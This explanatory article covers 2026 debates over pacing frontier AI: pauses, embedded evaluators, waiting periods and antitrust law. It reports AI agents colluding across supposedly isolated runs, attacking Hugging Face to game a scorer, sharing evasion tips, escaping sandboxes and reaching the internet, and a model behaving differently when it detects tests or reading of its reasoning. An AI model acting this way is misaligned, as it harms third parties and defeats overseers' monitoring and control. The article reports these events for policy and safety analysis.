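# Slowing AI development, outside evaluators' access to AI companies, and antitrust exemptions for safety cooperation

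## The three proposals and the events that led to them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In September 2026, the heads of several of these companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan for developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and agree with one another on limits. The US government may have to relax competition law to allow such agreements.

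### How companies build and test models

A frontier model goes through roughly four stages. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the data well. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a scorer (often automated) grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The developer's own staff then use the model, often to write code and run experiments for the next one. Release to customers usually comes last. A company can slow down at any of these stages, but if it delays only the release, its staff can keep using the model.

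That internal work is the source of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Recursive self-improvement is "full" when no human takes part. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Anthropic Institute's description of that end point, a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic held in June 2026 that AI had not reached that point but was already speeding up AI development at an alarming rate.

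An evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Others look for misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue something other than what its developers and users intended. An embedded evaluator does this work inside the developer over a long period, with access close to an employee's.

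Competition law matters here because the developers are rivals, and customers lose out when rivals agree to make less or to improve their products more slowly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of the September proposals that courts apply it in two ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, regardless of their purpose or effect. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. A court could see a joint promise to build better AI more slowly as a limit on output, even if every party to it acted out of fear of an accident.

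### The pause letter of March 2023

The idea of slowing AI development reached a wide public three and a half years before Amodei took it up. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

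The letter has 31,810 signatures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, named the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the letter's first backers, and Musk signed too. The signatories could cite OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use. But no leading developer stopped for six months, and no government imposed a moratorium. Many technology executives rejected the call, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and Musk announced xAI that July.

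That letter already contained two of the three proposals of 2026, the slowdown and the outside check on it. The signatories asked competitors to stop together but did not discuss whether antitrust law allowed this.

In 2025 the Institute went further and published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than humans) until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, about four times as many as signed the pause letter.

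### The summer of 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran its models through ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The models ran as agents, issuing commands and acting on the results for long stretches without a person directing each step. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant each to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks began to look for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all shared, and turned part of it into a message board.

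METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They got as far as running their own code on its servers.

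METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, but they did not simply submit it because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the flags the agents already had would have passed. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Of the 533 agents established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in quickly.

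OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists the cloud company Modal Labs as a second victim, but according to METR, the agents got into a machine that one of Modal's customers was renting and did not breach Modal's own systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare its defences.

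On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The number had passed 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

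The employees asked for less than the campaigners of 2023 had. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberate pacing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi stresses that the letter sought the ability to slow down, and that people could sign without favouring a slowdown yet. That probably helps explain why so many people signed, and why both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

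By early September, some insiders wanted more than preparation. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several colleagues backed him publicly. One of them, Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Meanwhile, outside researchers had found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents made over 15,000 edits to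 a German programming wiki and used it to share tips on evading restrictions.

### Amodei's essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on Saturday 12 September, the same week that Coxon resigned. In it he gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, chiefly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He writes that a swarm of agents with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

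He describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. METR's evidence supports part of this description. Some agents did run experiments that were likely to wreck their own task because the results would help the others. But some of them had little to lose because they already expected the scorer to disqualify them, and other agents had pressed them to take part. The group also had conflicts at times, and it never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. The incident is good evidence that agents will cooperate on a large scale against their developer's wishes, but weaker evidence of how effective a more capable swarm would be. The timetable of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's own judgement.

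He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that third parties confirm they have done so. Training and technical progress would continue. The plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order.

*Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to that of employees. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have desks, access badges and company laptops, and according to Nolan they could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic immediately committed to this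 step, regardless of what its rivals did.

*Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. According to Holland & Knight, he suggests limiting the computing power used for training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. He concedes that some of this is legally difficult and, in a footnote, mentions government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions ("antitrust" is the American term for competition law).

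Under the proposal for global coordination, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The level below a full pause is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Until such agreements exist, Amodei would let US companies slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. He wants to widen that lead through chip export controls and protection against model theft.

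He also has to explain why he favours in 2026 something close to what he thought made little sense in 2023. He says that in 2023 nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer for laboratory research, but it does not fully address the 2023 letter, whose signatories also wanted time for safety protocols, auditors and regulators. Work on those could have started without more capable models.

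### The first responses

Berkowitz (2026) gives a timeline of the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, and an hour later Musk quoted it with the words "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Neither Berkowitz nor The Indian Express names Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, among the supporters, although Meta employees had signed the July letter.

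The heads of the four biggest laboratories had endorsed rather different things, although Berkowitz describes all four laboratories as endorsing a slower pace of development. According to Outlook India, Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. He also recirculated a July interview in which, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), he wanted competitors to examine one another's models before release. Hassabis tied his support to his own plan for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI saw no need to wait for legislation, including an antitrust exemption, which would place the companies' agreement outside competition law.

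Critics responded just as quickly. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the whole effort was a bid for favourable regulation. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposed arrangement a cartel. Within three days, President Trump had called the fear of AI a "hoax", according to the New Indian Express column.

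### How the proposals depend on each other

A developer that slows down loses ground if a competitor only claims to be slowing down too, and outsiders cannot easily check that claim. The New Indian Express column gives the example of a data centre that is training its own successor, which looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Verification therefore requires someone inside the company. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. A company can invite them without consulting its rivals, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI could each promise within hours to do so.

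Evaluators can show that the parties are keeping an agreement, but they can't make it lawful. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in June, Felstead pointed out that antitrust law might prevent it. Even negotiating an agreement may be a legal problem. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver that Amodei wants as permission for competing companies to discuss joint limits at all. Holland & Knight expect a court to view companies much more favorably if they jointly fund safety research but each set their own timetable, though that would not be a joint slowdown.

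Regulation would avoid the problem, because rivals would not need an agreement among themselves if a law bound every developer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which Amodei prefers regulation because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. But he expects legislation to take time, so he also wants voluntary standards. Altman's remark that nobody needs to wait for an exemption is true of outside evaluators' access and of any slowdown that a company is willing to undertake alone. It does not apply to a shared limit on computing power or on AI-run research, which no company can set by itself.

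## What pausing, slowing and pacing mean in practice

A company that decides to slow down alone has to choose which stage of its work to restrict, from pretraining to release, and when the restriction ends. In 2026 companies and journalists called nearly any such restriction a "pause". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and also announces that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. These positions are consistent because he uses "pausing" to mean halting development as a whole, while the delay affects one stage of work on one model.

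| Form | What it limits | Who can observe it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Building any system above a set level of capability, even for internal use | Inspectors who can see training and internal use | Only a change in the law |
| Pause of fixed length | A named activity, usually large training runs | Insiders, and outsiders whom the company admits | A date |
| Pause triggered by a threshold | Work with a model that reaches a set capability or lacks a required safeguard | Whoever runs the tests, usually the developer | Evidence that the safeguards are good enough |
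| Limit on the rate of progress | Growth in computing power or in measured capability | Anyone who can verify the measurements | Nothing, though the permitted level rises |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to help build its successors | Insiders who can see what staff use the model for | A set number of days after training |
| Delay of release only | Customers' access | Anyone, though outsiders may not know that a finished model exists | The developer's decision |

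The restrictions that outsiders can check most easily tend to restrain a developer least. Anyone can check whether a company is obeying a ban on selling a model, but the ban would still let its engineers use that model to write the training code for the next one, which only people inside the company can see.

### A ban and a pause in one bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and halt advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The ban alone would let companies keep building AI below that level of capability. The halt would stop advanced development for as long as Congress and regulators took to put the rules in place, which might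 be months or many years. Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, where a driver who only slows down still goes over.

The 2023 pause letter called for at least six months, so anyone could work out the earliest date companies could resume. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement asks for a prohibition that could be lifted once there is scientific consensus and public support, which in effect makes it a pause of unknown length.

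A ban on superintelligence is also difficult to apply in practice, because a developer learns what a model can do only by training it. Lawmakers would have to base the limit on something known before training, such as computing power, or accept that a company will sometimes find out only afterwards that it has broken the ban. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, raise a related objection to Amodei's plan for regulators to judge models case by case. According to Common Dreams, they argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to reliably determine a model's potential dangers, and that companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The objection applies to any rule that relies on testing to identify dangerous models, including a narrowly drawn ban.

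### OpenAI's halts from July to October 2026

OpenAI's first restriction of the summer affected only internal use. On 20 July the company reported that it had paused its staff's use of a new model that could pursue a task for long periods. The model often looked for a way to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, when the sandbox got in the way. On the same day, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training containers and then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

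OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, disclosed a larger halt. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

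The "two-week pause" in the headlines was one of several restrictions at OpenAI that ended at different times. OpenAI announced its length afterwards and had tied the halt to particular jobs rather than to a fixed period: hardening its training environments, attacking them to look for weaknesses, and extending its monitoring. The largest run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

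Another of them is the clearest case of a pause triggered by a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's set of rules for matching safeguards to capabilities. A model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. OpenAI paused all internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

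That pause ended in stages, as teams moved each kind of work into a more secure environment. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. Crossing the threshold had changed the conditions under which OpenAI could work with the model and delayed parts of its development, but did not stop it.

OpenAI also published unusually direct evidence of where the computing power freed by such a pause goes. The new restrictions on Astra took effect on 7 August. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using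 about a quarter of the chips and that the total in use fell by only about 2 per cent.

The researchers had found other uses for the hardware. This week of chip allocations shows that a restriction on one class of models can leave a company's total training effort almost unchanged. Experiments on weaker models may teach researchers less, though, so the allocations can't be used to measure how much progress OpenAI lost. OpenAI concludes that debates about the pace of AI should also cover how companies use the computing power that new controls affect.

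OpenAI also introduced a much smaller pause, which applies to single training runs. Automated monitors now watch all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, so it takes up some research capacity even when no alarm goes off.

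The broadest halt began on 20 September, after an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved.

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping them, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before the restart, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and faulty settings in OpenAI's own services, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and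 reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI itself decided when the condition for restarting had been met, and it announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A rival deciding whether to match the September halt would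 have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of what the halt covered and when it ended.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra belongs in a different row of the table. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided on 28 September to halt the model's rollout, after its researchers voiced safety concerns. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), adds that OpenAI had planned a public release in October and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. The decision covered only the release, and internal work on frontier models could continue once the wider halt ended on 1 October. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, so outsiders know the reason for the delay but cannot tell when it should end.

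### What Anthropic dropped and what it delayed

Anthropic once had a written threshold rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, explains the levels using the example of biological weapons. A level 2 model might give instructions for making a weapon, but not reliably and in no more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. If a model reached level 3 and Anthropic could not put the extra safeguards in place immediately, it had to take a temporary measure, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

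In February 2025 the company's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, soon to be released, might be useful for making such weapons. Amodei delayed the release by almost a week for further tests, which showed the model was less capable than they had feared. He called the decision painful because of pressure from competitors, although the delay was short and affected only the release.

Anthropic had also pledged in the policy to pause development itself if safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

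The rewrite made it harder to tell when Anthropic ought to stop. Under the old pledge, it was enough to test the model and examine its safeguards. Under the new policy, someone also has to know how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends partly on models its rivals have not shown to anyone. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei describes the leading US companies as often only a few months apart. If a few months do not count as a significant lead, Anthropic's policy may seldom call for a pause.

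Anthropic set a similar condition for a wider halt in June 2026, when it advocated a pause only if several well-resourced frontier laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Amodei rejected pausing in November, and it is unclear whether he still held this view. thezvi reads his remark about authoritarian states building AI first as an objection to an American pause that China does not join, and wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that bound everyone. Amodei's other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would count against even a universal pause. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely.

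Anthropic has slowed particular parts of its work. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which its staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks, with the tools and simulated systems a model needs to attempt them. Pausing the higher-risk environments removes the riskiest tasks while the rest of training continues.

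The delay announced on 30 November affects pretraining, the earliest of the four stages. Anthropic moved the start for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 after raising the safety and security standards it requires before training. Amodei emphasised that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters that make its models' weights harder to steal, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

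Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where US models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay uses up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The loss may be smaller, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the model that starts training in January may be better than the one that would have started in November. The delay is for "at least six weeks", so it has a minimum length but no fixed end, and it also depends on a standard that Anthropic itself will judge.

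Anthropic has evidently delayed some launches as well, but it has not stopped releasing frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, and quotes Amodei on "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially. It also says that Anthropic kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most capable lines. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out in November, the month of the essay.

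### Limits that rise as safeguards improve

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and people's capabilities grew. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether they can still reliably monitor what a model does. Amodei likewise wants companies to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

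Such a series of thresholds limits the rate of progress only indirectly. If safety research goes badly, development stops at the next threshold, but if it goes well, or if the required evidence is easy to produce, companies may move as fast as they would have without the thresholds. A limit on yearly growth in computing power, by contrast, would slow a developer whatever the state of its safeguards.

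Thresholds also require a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores mean better predictions. It is the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress on it, despite the commercial sensitivity.

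Pachocki, who put the idea forward on 22 November, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains that models make from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The agents that caused the alarm of 2026 rely heavily on those gains, so a company could make its agents much more capable without coming closer to a threshold defined by perplexity alone. OpenAI also calculates its figures on internal code, which outsiders cannot check. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists these weaknesses and adds that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should lie, who would verify compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on the thresholds among themselves, while Amodei wants them in law. Altman describes his proposal as a high-level idea whose details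 will matter a lot.

### How a waiting period works

Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would require a company that has trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a successor. Regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, once Anthropic has trained a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

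The rule is narrow. As described, it lets staff use the new model for safety research and older models for any research. It also doesn't forbid releasing the new model, so customers could in principle have it before Anthropic's own researchers could use it to develop its successor.

How much time a wait adds depends on how much the new model would have helped. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers describe no real company. Suppose that a new generation of models takes *T* days to build with the newest model's help and *S* days without it. During a wait of *D* days, the company works at the slower pace and completes a fraction *D*/*S* of the job. The rest then takes *T*(1 − *D*/*S*) days at the faster pace. Adding the wait gives a total of

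*T* + *D*(1 − *T*/*S*) days,

provided that the wait is shorter than *S*.

Suppose the work on a generation takes 120 days with the newest model (*T*) and 160 days without it (*S*), so the model shortens the work by a quarter. A 14-day wait to use the model then adds 3.5 days to the generation, and a 90-day wait adds 22.5. If *S* is instead 480 days, the model makes the work go four times as fast, and the same waits add 10.5 and 67.5 days. A wait adds more time when the model contributes more, because the company gets less done without it.

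If AI did nearly all the work, the wait would set a minimum time between generations. If *T* fell to 10 days while *S* stayed at 480, a company with no restrictions could produce a new generation every 10 days. With a 90-day wait, each generation would take about 98 days. A waiting period delays every generation, whereas a single delay such as Anthropic's six weeks pushes the schedule back only once.

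The calculation assumes that the newest model would have helped equally at every point. A company could reduce the effect by saving tasks that need little help from AI, such as repairing hardware or running security tests, for the wait. It could also release many small improvements and claim that none advances the frontier. And since the wait begins only after training, the rule as described does not clearly cover using a half-trained version to work on the next model. An evaluator would need records of which models the researchers used and for what purpose, and a definition of capability research that staff could not easily stretch.

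Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, objects that Amodei's periods are too short even if companies keep to them. Common Dreams quotes him saying that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The arithmetic partly supports his objection. A minimum of 60 to 90 days would rule out a new generation every week or two, but it would still allow roughly four to six a year. If each were a large advance, safety researchers would have two or three months to understand one model before its successor could be ready.

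## Would extra time make AI safer?

The case for slowing AI development depends on four claims:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to control them.
2. Researchers would use extra time to make AI safer.
3. The added safety is worth more than the benefits that arrive late.
4. A sudden jump after the slowdown would not cancel the gain.

Most people who want a complete halt accept the first claim but doubt that a slowdown would be enough to make the second true. Opponents of any slowdown tend to dispute the first or the third.

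### Whether capabilities are outrunning control

Developers check a model mainly by watching what it does in tests and by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes problems with both methods. Researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

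These findings show that as a model gets better at recognising tests, researchers learn less from its good behaviour in them. The findings don't show that Astra behaves worse outside tests. They support the first claim more directly than the attack on Hugging Face does, since a company with better monitoring might have stopped that attack early.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This figure doesn't establish whether safety research is falling further behind, because safety researchers use AI too. Their work falls further behind only if AI helps them less than it helps the people building more capable models. That seems likely, because benchmarks can quickly measure whether a model has become more capable, while it is often unclear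 what would count as success in alignment.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, the first claim compares two things that researchers cannot measure well. Lambert still prefers pacing to a pause. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, so does the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak thinks people would quickly lose control on the current path, and he wants them to keep it by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. His approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

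David Sacks thinks the fears are exaggerated. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says they are "becoming a panic", that politicians have a reason to amplify them before an election, and that companies can manage the risks. He makes a stronger argument in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He says customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably, and a developer whose product enables a damaging cyberattack faces enormous liability. After Hugging Face, he says, trading some power for reliability is good business.

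Companies respond to these incentives. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta was rapidly increasing the share of its work devoted to alignment because people need agents they can trust. He added that alignment could become the limit on how fast Meta scales up its models.

But market incentives work best against frequent, visible failures of moderate size, and Amodei wants extra time mainly for rare and very large ones. Customers punish only the failures they see, and they may not see one that happens during an internal test, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Liability also covers harm to outsiders, but a lawsuit cannot remedy extinction, and no company can pay out more than it owns. Amodei estimates that a botnet run by a more capable swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

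### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei has four uses for the time, which NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists:

- *Operations.* Companies would repair weaknesses in monitoring, sandboxes, data management and training environments.
- *Alignment.* Researchers would look for training methods that keep models safe as their capabilities grow.
- *Interpretability.* By studying what happens inside a model, researchers hope to explain behaviour they did not expect. Current methods are still limited.
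- *Testing.* Evaluators would develop broader tests and audits, since powerful models may evade the existing ones.

The best evidence that extra time helps comes from operations. Anthropic found and fixed 18,000 internal security issues during a weeks-long delay, and OpenAI closed several escape routes from its sandboxes during the 11-day halt that began in September. Outsiders can learn little from the 18,000 total about how many of the issues were serious or how many remain. Companies can also do this kind of work without slowing down if they hire enough people. A delay helps most when the experts are scarce and would otherwise be building the next model.

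It is harder to show that a few months would produce much progress in alignment. thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But he says Amodei's essays don't explain why careful operation would be enough for systems far more capable than people.

Many developers expect AI to close that gap. In *The Curve Bends You*, thezvi describes the plan, which is for companies to get current models under control and then have them do the alignment research for later ones. If this works, a month of delay is worth much more than before, because a company can run many copies of a model on safety problems at once. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period suits this plan because it exempts safety research.

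thezvi considers this close to the worst possible plan. Alignment, he argues, is among the hardest things for an AI to get right even if it means well, and each generation could amplify the mistakes of the one before. His objection is strongest where people can't check the results. If AI produces alignment research faster than people can review it, the reviewers become the bottleneck, and a slowdown would give them time to catch up.

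Another objection is that today's models may be the wrong ones to study. Amodei says the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach researchers much, and someone in 2029 might say the same about today's models.

In his formal analysis *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that safety research makes moderate progress until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because until then researchers can't examine the system that matters most. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, though Bostrom defines the term loosely. Once developers have such a system, he expects safety research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for about another year. After that, he expects progress to slow over several years until it almost stops, because the easier problems will have been solved.

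If this assumed schedule is right, developers should save most of their delay for the period after they have built the system and before they deploy it widely. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some of his scenarios developers should even speed up before the system is built.

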